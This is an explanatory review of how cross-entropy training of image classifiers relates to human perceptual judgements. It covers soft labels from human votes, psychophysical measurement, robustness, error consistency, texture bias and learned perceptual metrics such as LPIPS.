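# Cross-entropy training and human perceptual judgement

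## How classifiers are trained and how human perception is measured

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories. Developers usually train it on pictures labelled with one category each, using a formula called cross-entropy loss, which is low when the classifier gives the labelled category a high probability. A single label can be a poor record of what people see. *The Confusion is Real* (2026), a study of how deep networks mix up categories, includes a photograph labelled "boy". The people who sorted it answered boy, girl or woman, and only 42% of them agreed with the label on first seeing it. A network trained on this photograph in the usual way receives the label "boy" but no information about the other answers. Critics argue that this kind of training leaves out much of human perception, including what people confuse,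 what they find similar, what they find hard and which features they use. The question is whether this omission matters, and whether adding some of this information to training would make classifiers more accurate or harder to fool.

A classifier can depart from human judgement for different reasons that are easily confused. The loss function may penalize mistakes in a way that has little to do with how people see. The labels may contain too little information. The images may be unrepresentative, for instance if nearly every cow in the collection stands on grass. Replacing the loss function would not add information to the labels or make the images more representative.

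### From a picture to a loss

A colour photograph enters the network as a list of numbers, three per pixel. Each layer turns one list into another, using weights that training adjusts. The list a layer produces is the network's representation of the image at that stage. The last layer produces one score, called a logit, for each category. Logits can be any size, including negative.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that everything is positive and adds up to one. For logits y_1 to y_n, the probability of category j is

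z_j = exp(y_j) / (exp(y_1) + … + exp(y_n))

Suppose a network has only three categories and gives the photograph above the logits 2 for boy, 1 for girl and −1 for woman. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, and the probabilities are 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035.

Training then needs a number for how good that answer was. Accuracy looks like the obvious candidate, but Spratling and Schütt (2025), in *A margin-based replacement for cross-entropy loss*, explain why it will not do. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves the top-scoring category where it was, so accuracy stays flat and then jumps, and a flat function gives no hint of which way to move the weights. Cross-entropy changes smoothly. It compares the probabilities z with a target t:

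L = −(t_1 log z_1 + … + t_n log z_n)

In ordinary training the target is a one-hot label, which is 1 for the named category and 0 for all the others. Every term but one is then zero, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct category. In the example it is −log 0.705, or 0.35 (with natural logarithms). If the label had been "girl", the loss for the same output would have been 1.35. The training procedure calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, adjusts the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats this over the whole collection many times.

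A classifier can have a lower cross-entropy loss when its answer is wrong than when it is right, because the loss depends only on the probability assigned to the correct category. Spratling and Schütt give an example with four categories, of which the first is correct. Logits of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 rank the correct category highest and give a loss of 1.04. Logits of 0.6, 0.7, 0.0 and −3.5 rank the second category highest but give a lower loss of 0.98. The very low fourth logit frees up enough probability to raise the correct category's share despite the increase in the second logit.

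The cross-entropy formula works as well with soft labels, which spread probability over several categories, as it does with one-hot targets. Using a soft label requires a reason for choosing one spread over another.

### Measuring what people see

Psychologists have to infer what a person perceives from what that person does, because they cannot read off a list of probabilities as they can with a classifier. Psychophysics, which Gustav Fechner set out in 1860, does this systematically. *Informing Machine Perception With Psychophysics* (Dulay, Poltoratski and colleagues, 2024) describes how a researcher varies some aspect of a stimulus in controlled steps and measures how the person's experience changes. Several kinds of measurement matter for images, and they do not all measure the same thing.

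The simplest way to measure how people perceive images is to have many people name the same picture. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues did this in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), using the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten categories such as cat, deer and truck. Each participant saw 200 pictures, one at a time, with the ten category names around them, and clicked a name as quickly and accurately as they could. An obvious picture came up every twenty trials, and the researchers excluded the 14 people who got too many of those wrong. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 answers, about 51 per picture.

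What this yields is a set of vote shares. If 30 of 50 people click "cat" and 20 click "dog", the record for that picture is 0.6 cat and 0.4 dog. To express the disagreement as one number, Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, use the entropy of the shares, divided by its largest possible value:

H = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_K log p_K) / log K

where K is the number of categories. Unanimity gives 0 and an even spread over all ten categories gives 1; the cat-and-dog picture scores 0.29. People were unanimous on 35.7% of the CIFAR-10H images. Where they split, they did so along sensible lines: Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, found the most confusion between dogs and cats, horses and deer, and automobiles and trucks.

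Vote shares are easy to over-interpret. With 51 answers, a share near one half has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so small differences between pictures mean little. Each person also answers only once per picture, so a 60 to 40 split could mean that everyone was unsure or that two groups were each quite sure of different answers. The ambiguity also comes partly from the pictures' tiny size. Peterson and colleagues wanted low-resolution pictures because people make too few errors on sharp ones for fifty answers to be informative. Battleday and colleagues point out that such ambiguity comes from removing information, unlike the ambiguity between two clear but very similar things.

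Naming also depends on both what a person can see and how readily they commit to a word. Two-alternative forced choice is the usual way to separate the two. The observer must pick one of two options on every trial, even when unsure. In the standard design, which *Psychophysical measurements in children* describes for hearing tests, each trial contains two stimuli, and the target is equally likely to be first or second. A visual version might show a faint spot at the top or bottom of a screen. The experimenter knows in advance that someone who sees nothing will be right half the time. If the question were "did you see a spot?", a bold observer and a cautious one who see equally well would give different answers.

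Researchers also use the name more loosely, for any task with two permitted answers. Dulay and colleagues showed people two handwritten characters and asked whether they were the same symbol. In an earlier version of that article, *Guiding Machine Perception with Psychophysics*, Dulay, Poltoratski and colleagues (2022) blurred one character of the pair at one of five levels, because a task that everyone gets right gives no information about difficulty. A same-or-different task is convenient, but bias is again a concern, because a person may simply lean towards answering "same".

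If the experimenter varies the strength of the stimulus and plots the share of correct answers against it, the result is a psychometric curve. *Applying the Model-Comparison Approach to Test Specific Research Hypotheses in Psychophysical Research* gives a common formula:

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x; α, β)

Here x is the strength of the stimulus, such as its contrast, and F is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The threshold α sets where the curve rises, and β sets how steeply. The guess rate γ is the score of somebody who sees nothing, which is 1/m when there are m stimuli to choose from, or 0.5 when there are two. The lapse rate λ allows for mistakes unrelated to the stimulus, such as pressing the wrong key. With γ = 0.5, λ = 0.02 and a logistic curve for F, an observer at the threshold is right 74% of the time. That is close to the conventional criterion of 75%, halfway between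 chance and a perfect score. *Perception of saccadic reaction time* uses this criterion. Only α and β describe the person's eyesight. Researchers can plot the same kind of curve for a classifier by giving it pictures with decreasing contrast or increasing blur, then compare it with the human curve.

Response time can reveal differences that accuracy alone does not. Two people may both answer correctly, or one person may answer correctly on two pictures, but one answer may take twice as long as the other. *How hard can it be?* (2017) defines difficulty by response time, and records how long people needed to decide whether an object of a given kind was present in each of 11,540 photographs. That time can depend on clutter, the number and size of the objects, and whether something covers them.

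The usual theory of response times is the drift-diffusion model, which *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* summarises. In this model, evidence moves up and down in noisy steps until it reaches a boundary, and the person then answers. This takes longer if the evidence is weak or if the person has set the boundary further out to avoid mistakes, so a slow response may mean a hard picture or a careful observer. Averaging over many people helps with this ambiguity. Using keypresses instead of mouse clicks and explicitly telling people to be quick also help, and Dulay and colleagues recommend both. They also warn about online participants who rush through without trying or use a chatbot to do the task.

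None of these tasks measures similarity directly, so researchers often use the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. Shown a cat, a dog and a truck, most people will presumably pick the truck, which counts as a judgement that the cat and dog are similar. If a wolf replaces the truck, they may pick the cat instead. The third image sets the context for comparing the other two, and researchers can average out its effect by varying it. *From photos to sketches* scores the similarity of two objects as the share of trials containing both in which people picked the third object.

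The largest collection of this kind is THINGS. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million choices by 12,340 people about images of 1,854 objects. These cover only a small fraction of the 1.06 billion possible triplets. The choices reflect both perceptual properties, such as colourfulness, and conceptual ones, such as being an animal, so similarity here means more than looking alike. A network can be tested on the same triplets. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* computes the dot product of the network's representations for each pair of images, multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. The pair with the largest total is kept, and the remaining image counts as the network's choice. The score is the fraction of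 triplets on which this matches the human choice, with one third expected from guessing.

### The noise ceiling

No model can score perfectly on such a test, because people disagree with one another. The noise ceiling is the best score a model could achieve given that disagreement. Hebart and colleagues estimated it by giving the same triplets to many people, finding the share who made the most popular choice on each triplet, and averaging those shares. A model makes one fixed choice per triplet, so it gets the highest possible score by always matching the most popular choice. For example, if 40 people see two triplets, and 30 of them pick the same image on the first and 20 on the second, the shares are 75% and 50% and the ceiling is 62.5%.

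The ceiling for THINGS is about 68%, so a model that matched people on 64% of triplets would be close to the limit. This estimate of the ceiling is slightly too high because the most popular choice in a sample is partly popular by chance.

When the same person saw the same triplet twice, the two choices agreed 86% of the time. This too is an upper bound, because the repeat came after only 16 to 20 other triplets and people may have remembered their first choice. But the gap between 68% and 86% suggests that much of the "noise" is consistent differences between individuals, which a model of one particular person might capture but a model of the average person cannot.

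The same person may also label an image differently when they see it again. In *The Confusion is Real*, participants changed their label for 17% of repeated images, and 71% of participants changed it for the photograph of the boy. Participants who checked their own responses found at most two slips in 100 images, so carelessness explains little of this inconsistency.

The ceiling for brain recordings serves the same purpose but is calculated differently. Researchers show each image repeatedly and separate the variation in response between images (signal) from the variation between repeats of one image (noise). The ceiling is the signal's share of the total variance. If signal and noise are equally large, no model can explain more than half the variance in single responses. Averaging twelve repeats divides the noise variance by twelve and raises the ceiling to 12/13, or 92%. The ceiling therefore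 depends on the data and on how many repeats were averaged, so raw scores from studies with different ceilings are not directly comparable.

### Three kinds of robustness

Many proposals for more human-like training promise "robustness", and the word covers at least three things.

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's accuracy when each input is changed in the worst way a stated limit allows. An attacker who knows the classifier might alter every pixel of a cat photograph by an amount too small to notice, choosing the direction for each pixel so that together the changes turn the classifier's answer into "dog". The photograph counts as correctly classified only if no change within the limit produces a wrong answer.

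Corruption robustness is a classifier's accuracy on images degraded in ways not tailored to fool it, such as a street scene in fog. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built the standard test from fifteen types of corruption, including motion blur, snow and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. They distinguish corruption robustness, which concerns average-case performance, from adversarial robustness, which concerns the worst case.

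Robustness to distribution shift is accuracy on new images that differ in kind from the training images. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) illustrates this with Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background of most training photographs matches the type of bird. A classifier can do well on those photographs by relying on the background, then fail on a waterbird standing on land, even if the image is sharp and no attacker has altered it.

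An attack can affect a classifier much more than random noise of the same size. Take a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of d pixel values, with weights all of size w. If an attacker shifts every value by ε in the harmful direction, the effects add up and the score moves by εwd. If the shifts go in random directions, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by only εw√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the attack moves the score about 55 times as far as the noise does. Real networks are not weighted sums, but *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites proofs that they, too, can withstand random noise and remain vulnerable to attack.

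*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) scored 326 classifiers on all three kinds of robustness, using sketches, silhouettes and similar images for distribution shift. Adversarial robustness had no statistically significant correlation with either of the others. Improving one kind can even weaken another. Wang and colleagues show mathematically, for a simplified classifier, that training on adversarially perturbed data can increase or reduce its reliance on a misleading cue such as the background, depending on how closely the cue correlates with the label and how easy the genuine feature is to learn.

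## What cross-entropy keeps and loses of human judgement

Critics note that, with a one-hot label, cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the labelled category. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Complement Objective Training* that training therefore lowers the other probabilities only indirectly, because all the probabilities must add up to one. Peterson and colleagues argue that those other probabilities matter, since a network that confuses a dog with a cat will probably cope better with new pictures than one that confuses a dog with a truck. Dulay and colleagues object that a class label doesn't record how hard a picture is or what mistakes people make on it.

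Suppose 100 people look at a blurry photograph of a cat, and 70 call it a cat, 29 a dog and one a truck. Classifier A gives cat a probability of 0.70, dog 0.29 and truck 0.01, exactly like the people. Classifier B also gives cat 0.70, but gives dog 0.01 and truck 0.29. The label is "cat", so both have a loss of −log 0.70, or 0.36. If the target is the human vote shares instead, the losses differ a great deal:

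A: −(0.70 log 0.70 + 0.29 log 0.29 + 0.01 log 0.01) = 0.65

B: −(0.70 log 0.70 + 0.29 log 0.01 + 0.01 log 0.29) = 1.60

The one-hot label also moves A away from the human answer. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to each logit is the classifier's probability minus the target, z_j − t_j, and training moves each logit against its slope. For A with the label "cat", the slopes are −0.30 for cat, 0.29 for dog and 0.01 for truck, so training pushes the dog logit down 29 times as hard as the truck logit. If the target is the vote shares instead, A's slopes are all zero and training doesn't change A. B's slopes are 0 for cat, −0.28 for dog and 0.28 for truck, so training raises the dog logit and lowers the truck logit.

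Chen and colleagues' remedy would not help with this picture. They alternate ordinary training steps with steps that even out the probabilities of the wrong categories, which here means 0.15 each for dog and truck. Their extra term has the same value for A and B because it depends only on how uneven the wrong categories' probabilities are, not on which is higher. The evened-out answer has a loss of 0.82 against the human shares, which is worse than A's. The method does make classifiers slightly more accurate, so a loss can evidently use the wrong categories to improve a classifier without any information about people. The error of one network on CIFAR-10 fell from 7.56% to an average of 6.99%, and the error of another on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, fell from 24.7% to 24.4%.

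### The best answer is the target itself

The critics are right about what happens in the example, but the formula is not to blame. Adding and subtracting the same quantity splits cross-entropy into two parts, where t is the target, z is the classifier's output and Σ means a sum over categories:

−Σ t_j log z_j = −Σ t_j log t_j + Σ t_j log(t_j / z_j)

The part −Σ t_j log t_j is the entropy of the target. It does not involve the classifier, so training cannot reduce it. The remainder is the KL divergence between the target and the output, and it can never be negative. To see why, take the fact that log x is at most x − 1, with equality only when x is 1. It follows that

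Σ t_j log(z_j / t_j) ≤ Σ t_j (z_j / t_j − 1) = Σ z_j − Σ t_j = 0

and reversing the sign gives the KL divergence. (Categories with a target of zero drop out of the sum, which can only make the right-hand side smaller.) The divergence is zero only if the output equals the target in every category. In the example the entropy is 0.655. The divergence is 0 for A and 0.943 for B, which gives B its total of 1.598.

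Cross-entropy is therefore lowest when the classifier reproduces its target distribution. The best output is the human vote shares when those are the target, but complete certainty when the target is a one-hot label, because the label leaves out the 29 dog votes.

Labels do not even have to be soft for this to work. Suppose that every time the photograph comes up in training, a person drawn at random supplies a single one-hot label. The label is "cat" with probability 0.70, "dog" with probability 0.29 and "truck" with probability 0.01, so the average loss is

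0.70 × (−log z_cat) + 0.29 × (−log z_dog) + 0.01 × (−log z_truck)

which is the cross-entropy with the soft label. The slopes average out in the same way. Peterson and colleagues arrive at this result by asking what training is for. The goal is a low expected loss on labels that have yet to arrive, and if people are the source of those labels, the expected loss is the cross-entropy between the human distribution and the classifier's. They conclude that the best way to gather training labels is to sample them from people. The usual practice is to keep the majority answer, which gives the right target only if nobody would ever answer differently.

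This equivalence holds on average, but individual draws are noisy. Classifier A's loss is 0.36 if the drawn label is "cat", 1.24 if it is "dog" and 4.61 if it is "truck". If developers draw one label per picture and keep it, a large network may memorise "truck" as the label for this cat. Drawing a new label each time the picture is used avoids the problem, as does training on shares computed from many answers, like those in CIFAR-10H.

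### The same loss on other questions

Several proposals that sound like alternatives to cross-entropy still use it, but apply it to a different question. In the odd-one-out task, a network's representations give a similarity for each of the three possible pairs. The softmax function turns these similarities into probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the pair the person kept together. If a cat and a dog have a similarity of 3, and each has a similarity of 1 to a truck, the cat-dog pair gets a probability of 0.79. The loss is 0.24 if the person picked the truck as the odd one out. The target is one-hot, but it records which pair the person judged most similar, which no category label does.

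Dulay and colleagues' "psychophysical loss" is ordinary cross-entropy with a multiplier. When the network gets a picture wrong, they multiply the loss by a number that shrinks as people's average response time on that picture grows, so mistakes on quick, easy pictures add more to the loss. The multiplier changes how much each picture counts, but the best answer for any single picture is still complete certainty in the label.

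Cross-entropy works the same way whether the target category is correct or deliberately wrong. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, used it to make a model fail on the same pictures as people. The target was the correct category for pictures that people tended to get right, and the wrong category to which the model already gave the highest probability for pictures that people tended to get wrong.

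Some proposals use a different formula. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, add a squared-error term to cross-entropy when they train on brain recordings, because a recording is a list of measured strengths rather than a choice among options. But cross-entropy is usually adequate for judgements made as choices, and the debate should be about which choices to collect.

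### What better targets leave open

The loss is an average over the training images, so two networks that give the same probabilities on all of those images have the same loss, even if they respond differently to a picture taken in fog. Training on human vote shares for clear photographs may improve behaviour in fog, but the formula doesn't guarantee it, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

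The loss also does not depend on how a network reaches its answer. If every cat in the collection has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, a network can reach a low loss by using either. Asking more people to name the pictures would not help, because they would still say "cat".

Vote shares also do not express every relation between categories. A sharp photograph of a cat gets 50 votes out of 50, so its soft label is the same as its one-hot label and contains nothing about cats being more like dogs than like trucks. Votes were unanimous for more than a third of the tiny CIFAR-10H pictures, and people disagree less about sharp ones. A network may still learn something about the resemblance from the images, since cats and dogs share many visual features and similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs. But the loss would be just as low if the network's representation put cats next to trucks.

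### Early comparisons with people

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) compared people with three leading networks of the time on photographs degraded in twelve ways, including noise, blur, low contrast and rotation. They collected 82,880 answers from people in a laboratory. Observers saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit further processing in the brain, and then clicked one of 16 categories. The networks did about as well as people on changes of colour. People were more accurate on everything else, by a small margin for low contrast and a larger one for blur, rotation and uniform noise. As the pictures got worse, the networks increasingly chose from only a few categories, while people kept spreading their answers roughly evenly.

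The same researchers then trained networks on degraded pictures. The networks beat people on the type of degradation they had trained on, but the benefit hardly carried over to other types. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to people. The labels were correct throughout, so this failure concerns only how networks behave on images unlike those they were trained on.

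*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people and convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters, classify objects by shape or by texture. It used 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The instructions told human observers that there was no right or wrong answer. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, a widely used network, and between 17% and 43% for three other networks.

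They then trained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting, which usually preserved the object's outline but not its texture. The new network chose shape 81% of the time. It also withstood every degradation except blur better than the ordinary network, though it had trained on none of them. It was less accurate on ordinary photographs, with the correct category among its top five guesses 82.6% of the time, against 92.9% for the ordinary network. Training on both collections and then again on ordinary photographs eliminated this loss of accuracy.

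The architecture and the labels were the same in both cases, so the change in behaviour came from the images. Another result in that study explains why training on ordinary ImageNet had not produced this change. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to contain an outline, still had the right answer among its top five predictions 70% of the time on ordinary ImageNet, compared with 10% on the repainted images. Networks can therefore do well on ordinary ImageNet by using texture, and a new loss on the same photographs would not change that. However, *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) cites later work in which the size of the texture bias varies with architecture, training and, for models that also process text, the wording they receive.

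Two systems can have the same accuracy and still fail on different pictures. To measure this, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy: quantifying trial-by-trial behaviour of CNNs and humans*, introduced error consistency. It starts from the share of pictures that two observers both get right or both get wrong, c_obs, and subtracts the share expected by chance. For observers with accuracies p and q, that is

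c_exp = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Two observers who each get 80 out of 100 pictures right would agree on 68 by chance, with four errors in common. If they have twelve errors in common, they agree on 84, and κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32, or 0.5. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and a κ of 0 means their errors overlap no more than chance.

On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, the average κ was 0.331 between two people, but only 0.068 between ResNet-50 and a person. It was 0.066 between a person and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the visual cortex, while κ between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 was 0.711. Networks with quite different designs agreed with one another more than people did. Their shared training images may explain this, but all sixteen networks were trained on ImageNet, so the comparison cannot show whether training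 on different images would have changed the result.

### Whether scale closes the gap

One reply is that these networks were small and trained on too few pictures. The best early support comes from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), which compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of unusual or degraded images. The best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets. Training set size had the biggest effect, and ordinary architectures trained on 14 million to 940 million images did very well.

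Error consistency improved less evenly. On sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures and pictures with conflicting shape and texture, more accurate models also made errors more like people's, and the models trained on the most data came closest. On the other twelve image sets, a large gap between models and people remained, and greater accuracy did not reduce it. Noisy Student, a model trained on 300 million images, was far more accurate than people overall but had poor error consistency.

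The 2021 study also tried to separate the causes. CLIP, a model that learned to match 400 million pictures to their captions, was close to people on every measure. To find out if better labels were the reason, the researchers had CLIP relabel all of ImageNet, once with its top choice and once with its full set of probabilities, and trained ResNet-50 on each version. Neither made the network more robust. This suggests that a soft label is no better than its source, but it is weak evidence against human labels, since CLIP's probabilities are not vote shares. Changing the training objective made little difference either. Eight networks trained without labels behaved much like ordinary ones. Three of them did better on noise and low contrast, but so did ordinary networks trained with the same random crops, colour changes and blur, so here too the images mattered more than the loss.

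A large training set may help simply because it already contains the kinds of distortion used to test the model. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found pictures with noise, blur and compression damage throughout a standard web collection, so a high score on those corruptions no longer shows that a model can handle something new. They designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, and tested 58 vision models and 19 people. The best models still matched or beat the best person, so exposure alone is unlikely to explain all of the progress in accuracy. But the models' error consistency with people ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for much older models. Li and colleagues conclude that the new models had become better without becoming more human-like.

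Wolff and colleagues give more recent scores on the 17 sets from 2021. ViT-22B has 22 billion adjustable weights and is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, and Imagen is an image generator that researchers turned into a classifier.

| | Error consistency with people | Shape choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
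| People (average) | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

All three models date from 2023 or earlier, so the table does not show how the leading models of 2026 would do. For the rows on blurred images, Wolff and colleagues blurred the test pictures before showing them to OpenCLIP, without retraining it. This halved the remaining distance to people, from 0.12 for Imagen to 0.06. The learned filter was trained on human successes and failures, and its score is slightly inflated because they fitted and tested it on the same pictures. Blurring also brought an older network, ResNet-101, to 80% shape choices, about what ResNet-50 had reached after training on repainted images.

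Their explanation is that people who see a picture for 200 milliseconds take in little of its fine detail, whereas the models received all of it. The blur that worked best roughly matches the filtering done by the human eye and early visual system at that exposure time. If this is correct, some of the apparent difference in learned strategy came from a difference in input. The texture bias would still be real, since networks that receive fine detail do rely on it, but a low score on these tests would be weak evidence against any particular loss function.

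The shape score can mislead because it ignores every picture on which a model chose neither the shape nor the texture category. A model could score highly by getting a few shapes right and choosing unrelated categories for all the other pictures. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) proposes a replacement dataset and measures sensitivity to shape and to texture separately. Its results fit earlier findings that using both cues improves accuracy on ordinary images, so it is not clear that a preference for shape should be maximised.

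Error consistency has a more basic limitation, because it conflicts with accuracy. A classifier that never makes a mistake agrees with a person exactly as often as the person is right. That is also the agreement expected by chance, so κ is zero. Wolff and colleagues calculate that the highest possible κ on these sets is 0.674, and that a model needs an accuracy of only 0.67 to reach it. A model well above human accuracy must therefore score as less human-like on this measure, and for many uses nobody would want to give up accuracy to raise κ.

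Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, made a finer comparison by testing models at matched levels of difficulty. They regrouped the human data by how far each degradation lowered people's accuracy, and left out pictures so damaged that people were guessing. Models trained on both pictures and text were the most consistently human-like. Convolutional networks resembled people more than vision transformers did on mildly degraded pictures, but less on badly degraded ones. People still agreed more with one another than with any model.

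Xu and colleagues also checked whether a model and a person who were both wrong gave the same wrong answer, as in the dog-or-truck question from the start of this section. On mild degradations, several models agreed with people almost as much as two people agreed with each other. So networks can learn much of the human pattern of confusion without vote shares, presumably because the confusable categories look alike. The critics are right that the one-hot loss is the same for classifiers A and B, but their example is somewhat unfair as a prediction, because a network trained on real photographs is more likely to end up like A.

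On some other measurements, larger models do worse. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) compared vision transformers with people's ratings of distorted images, and found that larger models, longer training and stronger data augmentation (random alteration of the training images) all reduced agreement. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a similar trade-off between accuracy on ImageNet and agreement with the image features that people use. Gokce and colleagues, however, tested more than 600 models on eight sets of brain recordings and found that models predicted brain activity better as training data and computing power grew, though with clearly diminishing returns. Adding training images helped more than adding weights.

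## Why human perception is hard to write as a formula

With a formula that predicted how different two pictures look to people, developers training a network could penalise it for treating similar-looking pictures differently, or decide which changes to a picture are too small to matter. The simplest candidate compares two pictures pixel by pixel, but it gives large distances to some changes that people miss and small distances to some that make a classifier fail.

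### Pixel distance

Suppose a greyscale picture of 256 by 256 pixels has a black left half (0) and a white right half (255). Moving the edge one pixel to the left changes a column of 256 pixels by the full range, but hardly anyone would notice. Suppose also that every pixel in an ordinary photograph of the same size changes by 4, up or down. Attacks on classifiers usually limit the largest change to any pixel, and by that measure moving the edge is about 64 times the bigger change. The L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, is 4,080 for the moved edge and 1,024 for the photograph. The sum of the absolute differences is larger for the photograph, but it would be larger for the picture if five such edges moved.

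A change of 4/255 per pixel can flip a classifier's answer if an attacker chooses the direction of each pixel's change. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the best-known example, in which a change of less than 1/255 per pixel made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon.

Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, tested whether people miss small shifts. They showed 30 people pairs of photographs side by side, with one shifted by up to nine pixels, and asked whether the two were the same. People answered "same" for 93.3% of identical pairs, 80.7% of pairs with a one-pixel shift and 56% with a two-pixel shift. The participants knew that some pictures might be shifted, which probably made them more alert than usual. Classifiers can also be more sensitive to small shifts than people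 are. Ghildyal and Liu cite an experiment in which a one-pixel shift changed a classifier's top answer on 30% of 1,000 images.

Changes of equal size can also differ in how visible they are. In a study in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people each saw 40 pictures altered by four attack methods, all with the same limit of 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from one method but only about 30% from each of two others. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) describes the Thatcher illusion, in which a face with its eyes and mouth turned upside down looks grotesque, but the change is hard to see when the whole picture is upside down. The pixel distance between the altered face and the normal one is the same in both orientations.

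### Comparing network features

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, compared what a trained network computes from two pictures instead of comparing the pixels. Their metric is called LPIPS, for learned perceptual image patch similarity. Both pictures go through the same network, such as AlexNet, an early image classifier. At each of several layers, the network produces a list of numbers for every position in the picture, and each number records how strongly some visual pattern is present there. LPIPS scales each list to length one, subtracts one picture's list from the other's and squares the differences. It multiplies each squared difference by a weight for that pattern, averages over positions and adds up the layers:

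d(x, x′) = Σ_l (1 / (H_l W_l)) Σ_{h,w,c} ω_lc (y_lhwc − y′_lhwc)²

Here l is the layer, H_l and W_l are its height and width, h and w give the position, c is the pattern and ω_lc is its weight. Suppose there are only two patterns, with scaled values of 0.6 and 0.8 at some position in one picture and 0.8 and 0.6 in the other. If the weights are 1 and 0.5, that position contributes 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06.

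The weights are fitted to human choices. Zhang and colleagues collected these in a dataset called BAPPS. In each trial, a person sees a small patch of a photograph and two distorted versions, and picks the version closer to the original. The distortions include noise, blur, compression, shifts and flaws typical of images produced by neural networks. The patches are only 64 by 64 pixels, so that people judge visual detail more than the meaning of the scene. During fitting, a small extra network turns the two versions' distances from the original into a probability that a person would pick one over the other, and cross-entropy compares that probability with the human answers. If two people disagree, the target is 0.5.

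A metric's score on a trial is the share of people who agree with it, so choosing the version that four out of five people chose earns 80%. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| | Artificial distortions | Outputs of real image-processing programs |
|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 68.9 | 60.3 |
| SSIM, a hand-built metric | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Untrained network | 70.6 | 61.1 |
| AlexNet, trained to classify | 76.8 | 65.0 |
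| LPIPS, only pattern weights fitted | 78.7 | 65.3 |
| LPIPS, whole network fitted | 80.6 | 64.3 |
| A person | 82.6 | 69.5 |

Zhang and colleagues calculate the human ceiling of 83% on artificial distortions from the chance that two random answers agree, which is p² + (1 − p)² if a share p of people picks one version. A metric can score higher by always choosing the majority answer, so this is not a noise ceiling of the kind used for THINGS. The estimate is also too high, because p comes from only five answers and the formula pairs each answer with itself a fifth of the time. Removing those pairs lowers 82.6% to about 78%, and 69.5% to about 62%. The best learned metrics therefore predict people's choices on this task at least as well as another person's choices do.

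AlexNet learned to classify images from one-hot labels, without human similarity judgements, yet it predicted those judgements much better than formulas designed to do so. This weakens the critics' case about low-level visual similarity. Networks trained without category labels scored about as well, so the labels were not essential. But better classifiers are not reliably better at judging similarity. Zhang and colleagues found a positive correlation between the two abilities, whereas *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites later work in which more accurate classifiers sometimes made worse metrics.

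Fitting the whole network to human choices raised its score on the distortions in the training data but slightly lowered it on the outputs of real programs, evidently because the network had learned something specific to the training distortions.

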